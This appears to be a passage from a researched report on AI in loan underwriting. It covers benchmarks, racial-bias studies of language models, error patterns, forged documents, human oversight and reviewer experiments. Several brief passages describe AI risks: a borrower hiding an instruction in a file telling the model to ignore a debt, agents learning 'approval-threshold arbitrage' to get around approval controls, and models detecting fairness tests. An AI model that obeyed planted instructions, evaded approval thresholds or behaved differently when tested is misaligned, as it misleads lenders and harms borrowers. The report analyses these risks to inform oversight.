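| Model | Exactly right | Yes or no | List of transactions | List of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0% | 89.3 | 79.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 97.0 | 72.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 94.6 | 72.3 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.4% | 36.3 | 63.0 | 85.0 |

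The best models did well on yes-or-no questions and much worse when they had to pick out every relevant transaction. Gemini included at least one wrong transaction in 37 percent of the list questions but never left out a right one. This resembles the tendency to over-flag at Erste Bank. A lender usually loses some time checking an extra transaction, but a missing one could hide a debt.

The developers read 36 of Gemini's wrong answers on these lists. In a third, it misjudged what a transaction was, for example by counting a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In others, it accepted rent payments that exceeded the stated total or assumed that every wire transfer was international. These are mistakes of interpretation, but the test left out errors in reading scans because the bank statements were already structured data.

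The developers then told the models to rate each transaction from 1 to 5 and kept only those rated 5. Gemini's overall F1 score rose from 80.8 to 83.6. Gemini now included a wrong transaction in 29 percent of the list questions, but left out a right one in 3 percent. With GPT-5.5, the share of questions with an omission rose from about 1 to 8 percent, so a lender has to decide which kind of error is worse. Part of the improvement may have come from telling the models to think out loud, which the original instructions had told them not to do.

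The scores probably understate the accuracy lenders can now get, since newer models have come out and a commercial product would use more careful instructions. Tidalwave, a mortgage technology company, helped fund and write the study and could benefit from the finding that general-purpose models are not good enough.

Some benchmarks include tasks closer to a credit analyst's whole job. In one task in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), an AI agent receives three years of a manufacturer's accounts, the audit report and the notes, and must analyse them and make a credit recommendation. A harder task concerns a fast-growing company with non-recurring items in its results, which calls for the same judgement as the insurance gain. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests investment banking work, with 62 tasks on mergers and acquisitions but only 15 on leveraged buyouts and credit models and two on how much debt a company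 can carry. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests how well agents build financial spreadsheets. A lender comparing products should ask for the results on credit tasks, because an overall score may mostly reflect other work.

### Racial disparities in mortgage tests

An AI system can be accurate on average and still treat similar applicants differently. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each application, varying only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

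The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points had the same effect. The model also suggested interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

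They repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all available in April 2024. All eight suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most also approved them less often. Averaged across the models, the approval gap was equivalent to 52 credit-score points.

When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws instead removed about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the rate gap.

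Cook and Kazinnik (2025) argue in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that such instructions may hide the bias without removing it. They found racial gaps in open models from 2024, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and traced how information about race moved through them. They then adjusted the models' internal activity directly, which reduced the gaps by a third on average. A hidden bias could return when the lender changes its instructions, although the measured outcome matters more to an applicant than what happens inside the model.

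Lenders would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so the tests that use names are more realistic. In Bowen and colleagues' version with names, the gaps were much smaller, at 1.3 percentage points for approval and 0.10 for the interest rate. Later studies with names have found little or no difference in approvals.

| Test | Models | How race was signalled | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
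|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| The same, with "use no bias" | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated | None | 0.14 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Names | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3 | Names | 0.14 points | Not tested |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five newer models | Names | None detected | Not tested |

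In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran 1,500 matched pairs of invented mortgage applications through Gemma 3, an open Google model. Approval rates for the two groups were 27.27 and 27.13 percent, a difference of two applications, but the model still represented the two groups' names differently internally. By adding that difference back at a sensitive point in the model, the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions in one direction. They also produced biased decisions by having another AI model reword the prompt, and by training fewer than 6,000 adjustable values in the model. A bank whose model passes a fairness test should therefore repeat the test after changing the prompt or retraining the model.

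Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. For lending, however, they had only 12 basic credit files and could not rule out a small penalty when a model ranks applicants side by side.

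They also found that models nearly always recognise an obvious fairness test, such as one application under four different names. Repeating Bowen and colleagues' test with stated race might therefore measure how newer models behave when they detect a test. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. A lender can't assume that its current model has the same bias as a 2024 model, or none.

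Neither of the newer lending studies asked the models for an interest rate, although all eight older models showed a gap in interest rates. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the credit files for Vohra and Ravikiran's study, does include pricing and notes that a test of approvals alone cannot detect discrimination in price.

Bias can also enter while AI prepares the credit file. *MortarBench* inserted deposits from people with different names into bank statements and asked seven 2026 models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models picked deposits from people with English names 16 percent of the time and from people with non-English names 74 percent. The wording "could be" invites guesses, and the test used only ten names per language, but the gap is very large. A customer with relatives called Fatima or Wei might have to explain more deposits than one with relatives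 called John, even if a person makes the final decision without bias.

### What to compare AI with

Human lenders' decisions also show racial disparities. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, found that observable risk explained most of the racial difference in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risks the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of it. The remaining gap is much smaller than the 8.5 points for GPT-4 Turbo with race stated, and similar to its 1.3 points with names. The comparison is rough because an experiment can change only the applicant's name, while a study of real loans has to adjust for every other difference between borrowers.

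Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in slides also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, compared GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates with what real lenders charged, using 1,000 real loans with known credit scores and repayment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, and after adjusting for credit quality, there was no significant gap in the interest rates lenders charged them. GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates showed no significant gap either, unless the model was given the borrower's race, in which case they were 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers.

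A fair test of AI at spreading and policy checks would compare, on the same files, the existing process, in which an analyst prepares the work and a colleague checks it, with AI plus whoever reviews its output. Neither Voboril nor *MortarBench* made this comparison. AI was 77 percent accurate on 188 cases, but the study didn't test loan officers on them, and they might also have got some wrong. Without a measured error rate for the outsourced team, a bank can't tell whether AI has made the work more or less accurate.

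Past human work is also an unreliable standard for scoring AI. If Voboril had treated the staff's list of exceptions as complete, the missing collateral that the checker flagged would have counted as a false alarm. A bank would do better to have two experienced analysts spread a set of old files separately, resolve their differences, and then score both the original work and the AI's against the result.

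Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per field or per spread. If a system gets 99 percent of fields right, a spread has 100 fields, and errors are independent, the chance that a whole spread is correct is about 37 percent (0.99 to the 100th power). A seller can therefore advertise 99 percent accuracy while nearly two-thirds of the spreads contain a mistake. Most of those mistakes may be harmless. A lender most needs to know how often an error moves the DSCR across the policy minimum or changes the risk rating, and an average over all fields does not measure that.

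### Shared and scattered errors

Two processes with the same error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 files and makes an error in 2 percent of them, or 20 files. If tired analysts make these errors at random, some figures will be too high and others too low, so the effects on the bank's portfolio will partly cancel out.

Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 borrowers received an insurance payment and the AI system treats these payments as recurring income. Again 20 files are wrong, but this time the DSCR is too high in all of them. The bank will tend to approve loans it should have refused or sent to a more senior approver, and it will repeat the mistake with next year's files. Other banks that use the same model with similar instructions may make the same mistake.

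*MortarBench* offers some evidence that AI errors follow this pattern. The benchmark has two versions of the documents for each question and answer. Gemini got the second version wrong 76 percent of the time when it had got the first wrong, but only 7 percent of the time when it had got the first right, a ratio of 10.7. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and at least 3 for every model tested. *MortarBench* concludes that most errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance. Part of the pattern may be due to some questions being harder than others, which would produce repeated errors in people too.

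Human teams also share errors when everyone follows the same faulty manual, but any member of a 15-person team might question whether the insurance gain belongs in operating profit. Running the same model 15 times is a much weaker safeguard, because the model in the OCBC tests often repeated its own mistakes.

A shared error, however, is easier to correct once someone notices it. If the bank checks 50 of the 1,000 files at random, the sample has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the 20 with an insurance payment. If the checker recognises the mistake, the bank can search all its files for insurance payments, correct them together and change the instructions. Finding one analyst's typing error does little to help the bank find the other 19. Random samples are more likely to miss rare items, so a bank should also pick files with unusual features, such as asset sales, legal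 settlements or a change of accountant.

### Forged and altered documents

Even an AI system that makes no reading errors can produce wrong figures from a forged document. Suppose the manufacturer earned an operating profit of $800,000 but altered its accounts to show $900,000, raising its DSCR from 1.15 to 1.25. If the system copies $900,000 into the template, an ordinary accuracy test will count the field as correct, because the test compares the template with the document, not with what the company earned. An offshore analyst who copied the figure would have made no copying error either.

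Arithmetic tests catch careless forgeries. If the manufacturer changes only the profit line, the total will no longer match the lines above it, and software can check this in every file. A more careful forger would also raise sales by $100,000 and add the same amount to unpaid customer invoices and to the owners' equity. Leaving tax aside, the accounts would then balance, and every total would agree. An experienced analyst might still wonder why customers suddenly owe so much more. An AI system could also flag the increase if its instructions include such comparisons. One of the harder *FinEvo-Bench* tasks similarly requires the agent to find warning signs in the accounts of a manufacturer suspected of misreporting.

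Evidence that the borrower cannot edit is the stronger defence against forgery. A bank can get tax records directly from the tax authority, take transactions from the borrower's bank through a data connection, or ask the borrower's large customers to confirm what they owe. *MortarBench* includes questions on whether payroll deposits match the employer named in the application, which would expose a forger who changed only one of the two documents. If the forger changed both to match, "yes" would be the correct answer for the documents supplied, and the forgery would go undetected.

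Forgery also makes shared errors more dangerous, because people can search for them deliberately. A fake bank statement that passes an AI check once will probably pass again, so a dishonest loan broker could reuse it for many borrowers, whereas a second human analyst might catch it. A borrower might also hide an instruction in a file for the model to ignore a debt. But software can compare every incoming document with all earlier ones and find supposedly different companies with identical transactions, which an analyst who handles a few files a day would be unlikely to notice. A bank can test both AI and human review by planting altered documents among ordinary files and counting how many each one catches.

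## Where do people still make or check the decision?

People still approve large business loans, but many lenders decide small consumer loans without anyone reading the application. Others have people look only at the applications that software flags. All of these lenders can truthfully say they have a human involved, or "in the loop" in industry terms, but those people do very different jobs.

In *The Mills Review* (July 2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) argues that when a firm says a person is in the loop, it must also specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how the firm records and follows up their objections.

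### Where a person can intervene

A lender can place people at seven points, starting before the first application arrives and ending long after it has paid out the loan.

| What the person does | What they see | What they can change | What they cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets policy and cut-offs | Approval rates and losses for groups of borrowers | The criteria for all future applications | A mistake in one borrower's file |
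| Corrects extracted figures | A figure beside its source page | That figure | A correctly copied figure with the wrong meaning |
| Reviews flagged cases | Files that failed a test or fell near a cut-off | The result for those files | Errors in files that passed |
| Approves each loan | The memo, the ratios and the risk rating | The decision and the terms | Facts that the memo leaves out |
| Samples decisions afterwards | Finished files, including some that nobody flagged | Instructions for future files | Rare errors outside the sample |
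| Hears an appeal | The borrower's objection and some of the file | That borrower's result | Loans approved by mistake |
| Stops the system | Alarms, totals and complaints | Whether the system runs | Errors too small or steady to set off an alarm |

A policy change affects more borrowers than any individual approval. If 4,000 of a lender's applicants each year score between 650 and 660, managers who lower the cut-off from 660 to 650 approve all 4,000 with one decision. They work from results for whole groups, so they can't see that one applicant's score is wrong because a credit bureau mixed up two people with the same name. They are also slow to learn how the change turned out, since a borrower may take a year or more to fall behind on payments.

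Software chooses which figures people correct and which flagged files they review, and too many flags can be as harmful as too few. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) warns that when alerts duplicate one another or there are more than staff can review, managers start to disregard serious warnings. A team that clears 50 alerts a day and receives 60 will be 200 behind after 20 working days. Staff can start spending less time on each alert without asking anyone, while hiring people or raising the threshold for an alert needs a manager's approval.

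An appeal can give the lender new information, such as the reason for an unusual payment. But only rejected applicants have much reason to appeal, so appeals are unlikely to catch a mistake that overstates a borrower's debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) and leads the lender to approve the loan.

Appeals can also take too long to help. Vijayasankar, Genpact's global officer for AI agents, describes how an automated fraud system froze the account of a textile exporter in Tiruppur, India, after a seasonal rise in payments abroad. The exporter needed eleven days, three branch visits and a formal complaint to regain access, and by then a credit line for day-to-day costs had lapsed. Vijayasankar does not name the bank, and the system was checking for fraud, not making a credit decision.

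Stopping the system is the bluntest control. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a suggestion from members of a British group of regulators and firms that some high-risk uses of AI may need "circuit breakers" defined in advance. For example, a lender might halt automatic approvals if the approval rate moves by more than five percentage points in a day. This would catch a software update that suddenly drops minus signs, but not a mistake that has been in the system since it started, because that mistake would cause no sudden change in the approval rate. The lender also needs someone to do the work while the system is off. If it has ended its contract with the offshore team, stopping the AI may mean stopping lending, which managers will hesitate to do.

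### A small consumer loan decided automatically

Some lenders pay out small loans without anyone reading the application. For a $3,000 loan, the lender's software can fetch a credit report, calculate a score, compare it with the cut-off and give an answer within a minute. Vijayasankar reports that non-bank lenders in India process thousands of loan applications overnight in this way, with no human intervention.

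The people involved are the managers who set the cut-off, the staff who test the scoring model, and whoever later reviews samples or complaints. They influence every loan but don't decide individual applications. Their role would hardly change if the lender replaced its scoring model with a newer kind of AI. The FCA makes this point by distinguishing automation from autonomy. If a loan assessment is already automatic, adding AI to it takes no further decision away from a person.

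A rejected applicant may be able to have a person review the decision. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* explains that British law, for instance, gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. How much that helps depends on what the lender lets its employee do. An employee who can open the credit report, correct a mistake and run the application again can change the result, but one who sees only the score and a refusal code can only confirm that the computer refused the loan.

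Some relevant facts never reach the model. Someone borrowing under pressure from a relative, for example, may have an excellent credit score. *Look before you leap*, from the British lenders' trade body CCTA, accepts that AI can spot warning signs but argues that judging whether a customer is vulnerable still takes a person who listens and asks questions.

### A small-business loan with review of flagged cases

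Suppose the manufacturer with the $100,000 insurance gain applies to a bank whose AI system spreads the accounts, checks them against policy and recommends a decision. An underwriter reviews every file with a doubtful figure, a missing document or a DSCR below 1.20. For the other files, the bank follows the system's recommendation. Few US banks approved business loans automatically when the FDIC surveyed them in 2022, so this arrangement is still more common for consumer loans.

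If the system treats the gain as recurring income, the DSCR is 1.25 instead of 1.15, no test fails, and nobody opens the file to find the mistake. Errors that make a borrower look weaker tend to produce a flag, which gives the underwriter a chance to correct them, while errors that make a borrower look stronger tend to pass. Over many loans, the bank's borrowers will therefore be somewhat riskier than its figures indicate.

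Better underwriters would catch only some of the missed errors, because they review only the files that the tests flag. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error. The tests flag 150 files, including 25 of those 40, and the underwriters correct 20 of those 25. Of the 20 errors that remain, five were missed by an underwriter and 15 are in files that no underwriter received. Even perfect underwriters would catch only the five, so the bank would gain more from improving its tests or sampling the unflagged files.

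The FCA's review describes five roles for a person who works with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool, while an observer only monitors what it does. The review illustrates the consultant role, in which AI recommends and a human decides, with a case much like this one. AI recommends decisions on loans to small and medium-sized businesses, and underwriters "guide edge cases". The description fits the edge cases, but when nobody opens an ordinary file, the underwriter is closer to an observer and may not know the file exists.

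### A large corporate loan put to a committee

When a company asks for an $80 million credit line, a banker meets its management, an analyst reviews the accounts and a memo goes to a committee of senior staff. The committee can refuse, lend less, raise the price, ask for collateral, tighten the covenants or send the file back with questions. An underwriter who works through flagged applications rarely has as many choices or as much time for each borrower.

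Committees often question a borrower's EBITDA, its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Borrowers like to add back costs that they describe as one-off, which raises EBITDA and makes their debt look smaller relative to earnings. The Legal 500 article describes a traditional committee meeting in which someone asks whether these additions have become too creative. Committees still meet, but AI may have spread the accounts, rated the risk and compared the borrower with its competitors beforehand. If the AI accepted the borrower's own figure and gave only a single number for EBITDA, the memo would not show members any adjustments to question.

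According to the same article, a good memo explains why the deal makes sense, which risks matter and how the bank will limit them. An AI-written draft might list fourteen risks correctly but give them all equal weight. The committee would then have plenty of information about the company but little idea of what worries the banker who has met its management.

So the committee members make the decision themselves, unlike the staff behind the $3,000 loan, but they still rely on information that a person or software selected for them. They can reduce that reliance by asking for the original accounts or a list of every adjustment, or by speaking to the analyst.

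### How a tool gains influence without anyone deciding it

The Legal 500 article describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool to help with financial spreading. The tool later starts to flag covenant headroom, the margin between a borrower's ratio and the level it promised to maintain, and then to draft parts of the credit memo. Portfolio managers, who look after existing loans, come to rely on its alerts, and eventually the bank's risk ratings start to change with the tool's output. The tool is now part of underwriting, but nobody has updated the credit policy, the bank's list of models or its programme for testing them.

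Each step is reasonable on its own. A tool that already holds the manufacturer's accounts can calculate its covenant headroom with almost no extra work, and an analyst who sees that figure will naturally put it in the memo. Nobody needs permission, because credit policy usually focuses more on who may approve a loan than on who drafts a paragraph. Some changes may come from outside the bank. Members of the group that discussed circuit breakers noted that firms have limited control over changes their suppliers make, often at short notice. A bank could acquire a drafting feature in a routine update.

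The change matters most when it affects the risk rating, because at many banks a better rating allows a less senior person to approve the loan. A tool that changes ratings can therefore affect who checks its work. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at Deloitte describe a related danger in groups of AI agents, which they call "approval-threshold arbitrage". The agents learn to get around an approval threshold without being told to evade controls, and each step appears to comply with policy. In lending, the agents might repeatedly make small adjustments that leave borrowers just above a DSCR of 1.20. Goss and colleagues present this arbitrage as a possibility and give no example of a bank where it has happened.

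The Legal 500's bank is also invented, but the FCA has found a similar problem at real firms. Some had deployed AI tools before setting up governance, so they had no clear way to raise concerns or challenge decisions when risks appeared, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also said that its examples of good and poor practice cover AI embedded in another system and AI that staff use to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They therefore cover a spreading tool at a British lender even if a person signs every loan.

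A bank can look for this kind of shift in its own records. The Legal 500 article recommends asking whether people can override the tool and whether the bank keeps track when they do. If analysts changed 12 percent of the suggested ratings in the first year and 2 percent in the third, the tool may have improved, or the analysts may have become less willing to change its ratings. To find out which, the bank could ask analysts to rate a sample of borrowers before they see the tool's ratings, and compare the two. If the analysts' independent ratings still differ from the tool's as often as in the first year, the analysts have probably become less willing to disagree.

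### When the approver becomes the first human reader

Under the usual offshore arrangement, one analyst put the borrower's accounts into a standard format and a second checked the work before the approver saw a memo. An AI system can take over both jobs. If it does, and the loan officer only passes documents along, the approver is the first person to read about the borrower's finances, and usually reads the AI's summary instead of the accounts.

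How much protection the bank loses depends on how often each person used to notice a problem. Suppose, using invented rates, that the preparer spots an item like the insurance gain 40 percent of the time, the checker spots 30 percent of those the preparer misses, and the approver spots 20 percent of the rest. The approver's rate is the lowest because the memo hardly mentions the fire.

| | Preparer, checker and approver | Approver alone |
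|---|---|---|
| Share of such items missed | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 34% | 80% |
| Share noticed | 66% | 20% |

To keep the bank as safe as before, the AI would have to catch 58 percent of these items, as the preparer and checker did together. A good system may catch more, because it can read every note in every file without getting tired.

Analysts on the old team could also notice things they were not looking for. An analyst searching the notes for depreciation might come across a lawsuit or a change of accountant and tell the loan officer. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes a firm's culture as an unofficial early warning of problems that its systems miss, and quotes the New York Federal Reserve's chief risk officer, Mihaela Nistor, who called it "a backup system for judgement". This may not have worked very well offshore, because an analyst with a daily quota and no contact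 with the borrower had little reason to pass on a vague doubt, and the loan officer may not have welcomed it.

Lenders may also gradually lose expertise, because many approvers learned to read accounts by spreading them as juniors. If AI does all the spreading, later approvers will have to judge memos about accounts without ever having spread any themselves. According to the same article, about 60 percent of financial services leaders worry that over-reliance on AI may hold back their employees' critical thinking and judgement.

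A bank can avoid some of this by keeping a person between the AI and the approver. The outsourcing providers Evalueserve and Acuity do this by having their analysts review AI drafts. Vijayasankar suggests having a second AI system with a materially different design review the first one's work, and having human auditors check both. The idea extends an old banking rule that the person who starts a transaction can't also approve it. Two systems with the same design and training data would share many faults, so he argues that one can't provide independent oversight of the other.

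Even a different model could miss the insurance gain if the bank gave it the same instructions. A human checker might at least know how a fire affects a factory's accounts.

### How much autonomy firms give AI

The most widely repeated figure is that nearly 80 percent of organisations run AI agents in supervised modes, "with humans retaining final approval over most actions". It comes from *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations* (2026) by Genpact, which sells AI agents. The survey covered 545 senior executives in 11 industries and appears in full in *Autonomy requires trust in AI* (Daher, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which HFS Research produced with Genpact.

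The figure closely matches the answers to a question about attitudes. Executives gave the highest level of autonomy that their companies were comfortable operating:

| Highest comfortable level | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | 14% |
| Assisted execution | 34% |
| Supervised autonomy | 29% |
| Autonomy within one domain | 12% |
| Broad autonomy | 10% |

Daher and colleagues add the three lowest levels of autonomy to get 78 percent. If this is the source of "nearly 80 percent", the figure includes companies that did not want agents to have any autonomy. It also isn't specific to lending and doesn't measure how often a person approves an action. The survey is better evidence of general caution. About two-thirds of companies named assistants, simple task bots or tools that make recommendations as the most advanced kind of agent they had deployed or were developing. An AI leader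 at a large retail bank told the researchers that "what we actually approve are better assistants".

In the Bank of England and FCA's survey of financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. A further 55 percent involved some automated decision-making. Because these are shares of uses rather than decisions, the 2 percent could cover a much larger share of the decisions that customers receive. For example, a bank that uses AI to approve a million credit cards automatically, draft emails and summarise meetings has three uses, only one of them autonomous.

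A newer edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. It also reports a figure of 2 percent, but for the share of firms that had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy. The detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, according to the Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2 percent is about two firms. The two editions counted different things and surveyed different groups of firms, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

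Fewer than 10 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey had or expected to have AI agents that approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, Lewis Silkin reports. Approving customer outcomes is the closest of the three to a credit decision, so this is the best available evidence that few British firms intend to let agents approve loans. The figure doesn't cover the scoring models that already approve them.

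Autonomy looks far more common in other surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap is probably due mostly to what counts as autonomy, since an agent that fetches a missing tax return without asking has some autonomy but no power to approve a loan. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, suggests that higher levels of autonomy are found mainly at young technology firms, in well-defined and repeatable tasks. Banks were moving more slowly in 2025, when EY found that 52 percent had piloted AI agents and 16 percent had fully deployed them, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

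### Should a person approve every loan?

Those who want a person to approve every loan can cite the Legal 500 article, which argues that a credit file is supposed to show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. The article says AI can help prepare the file but can't supply that evidence. After a default, a court or regulator may want to know what the AI reviewed, ignored and assumed, and a named approver who read the file can try to answer. An approver may also know something that no test covers, such as that the manufacturer's owner is about to retire and has no successor.

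Many firms doubt that people can keep checking decisions this way as AI takes on more work. The Bank of England held roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records the view that AI agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Goss and colleagues write that placing a person at every step of an agent's work may be counterproductive, and that staff who handle large volumes may start to approve what they receive without properly checking it.

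These firms would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, and Deloitte sells advice on AI controls. The FCA has no such financial interest, but it also warns that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA found that firms can rely too heavily on manual checks and take false comfort from them.

The choice is partly about how to use limited hours. A lender that makes 500 small loans a week and gives an approver three minutes for each uses 25 hours. In three minutes, the approver can read a short memo and notice a contradiction, but can't search the accounts for an insurance payment. In the same 25 hours, a reviewer could fully check 25 randomly chosen loans. If 2 percent of loans contain the same error, the sample has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one in the first week, and an 87 percent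 chance over four weeks. If the reviewer recognises the error, the lender can correct it for every future borrower. After four weeks, however, the lender may already have made 40 faulty loans, and it generally can't demand its money back because of its own mistake.

Whether the three-minute approvals are worth keeping depends on how many errors they catch, which experiments on human reviewers can help to estimate. Almost nobody proposes removing the committee for an $80 million loan, because a week of a senior banker's time costs very little compared with the possible loss. Even Vijayasankar, who considers blanket human oversight wasteful, wants human judgement to remain available for credit refusals when a system is near the limits of its confidence. People disagree mainly about loans in between, such as the manufacturer's, which are too large to treat as one of thousands and too small to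 justify paying for days of analysis.

For those loans, a reasonable compromise is to keep a human approver while the bank tests the system, and to remove the approver only for types of loan where full reviews keep finding few serious errors. The bank would have to continue the reviews after removing the approvers, and many firms may not be ready to do so. According to the Legal 500 summary of the 2026 British survey, controls on data before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards.

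## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but in most experiments they miss many, and they also overrule advice that was right. In lending, people have improved on a model's recommendation mainly when they had information about the borrower that the model lacked. Those experiments involved staff who review scores and recommendations. The closest evidence on people who check text written by a language model comes from medicine.

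### Lenders who could adjust a model's credit limits

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that give trade credit, which lets business customers pay later for goods. All used Credit2B, a platform that scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. In December 2018, a random half received a slider that let them raise or lower the limit, with instructions to use it to apply their own expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures. Many lenders in both groups could already depart from those figures to some extent, so the experiment tested the effect of more discretion rather than comparing people with a machine.

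Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 percent more among the lenders with the slider. The improvement came from private borrowers with no social media accounts. For listed companies and private companies with accounts, the model did just as well without the extra discretion. Where many lenders competed for the same borrower, the slider made late payment worse. Lenders with the slider may have accepted this to win business, since their sales orders grew by 68 percent more than those of lenders without it.

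Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The model also dates from 2018. Current systems can process far more material about a small private company, so probably fewer borrowers remain about whom only a person has useful information. Still, the result suggests that reviewers are worth having when they have information the AI system may lack, such as a loan officer who visited the manufacturer after the fire. An approver who reads only the AI's memo has no such information.

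### Loan officers who overruled an AI system's refusals

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a more recent system at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender let AI decide every application. After a cap on interest rates limited how much the lender could charge risky borrowers, the AI refused too many of them, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. An officer receives the AI's recommendation on approval, amount, interest rate and term, then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour.

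The study covers roughly 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of them. The officers also lent more than the AI suggested, for longer and at lower rates (14.5 percent on average, compared with 18.2). Chen and colleagues estimated that the loans earned less on the officers' terms than they would have on the AI's, by an average of 0.5 percent of the amount lent. Some very bad decisions by officers pulled that average down, but the median difference was about zero, and officers did better than the AI on 52 percent of loans.

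This comparison is weak evidence on whether the lender should keep its officers. It leaves out the applications that officers refused. For loans that the AI would have refused, the comparison uses the amount and rate that the AI listed with its refusal, although the AI alone would have made no loan. It also assumes that borrowers who repaid at the officers' rates would have repaid equally well at the AI's higher rates.

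The study is more useful on when officers do well or badly. The table converts its estimates into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Associated change in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer used soft information, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit | +0.2 to +0.9 |
| Personal ties, or pressure to meet approval targets | −0.6 to −1.1 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere, or worked in an industry new to the officer | −0.7 to −1.4 |
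| Peak hours, or the half-hour before dinner | −0.2 to −0.4 |

In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, soft information helped more and personal ties did less damage, but difficult applications and fatigue did more damage. Other changes at the company could explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that an employer can improve overrides by changing what it rewards.

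*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports another, more encouraging lending experiment, in which people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. The researchers gave loan evaluators either limited or rich information about applicants, and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons for its recommendation. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the gains came from relatively few cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Evaluators spotted these mistakes mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

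Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely increased the number of overrides but made them more accurate. The evaluators approved good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu and Zhang report a similar pattern at a large Asian microloan company in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Evaluators there did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. That combination also reduced gender bias.

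### When reviewers overrule good advice

A reviewer can also do harm by disagreeing with a system that is right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports this tendency in a 2023 experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources.

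The bankers saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The applicants were real people who had received a sum worth about €4.30, seen it triple, and decided how much to pay back. Each banker earned what one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The recruiters did a similar task, choosing whom to hire for a mental arithmetic test.

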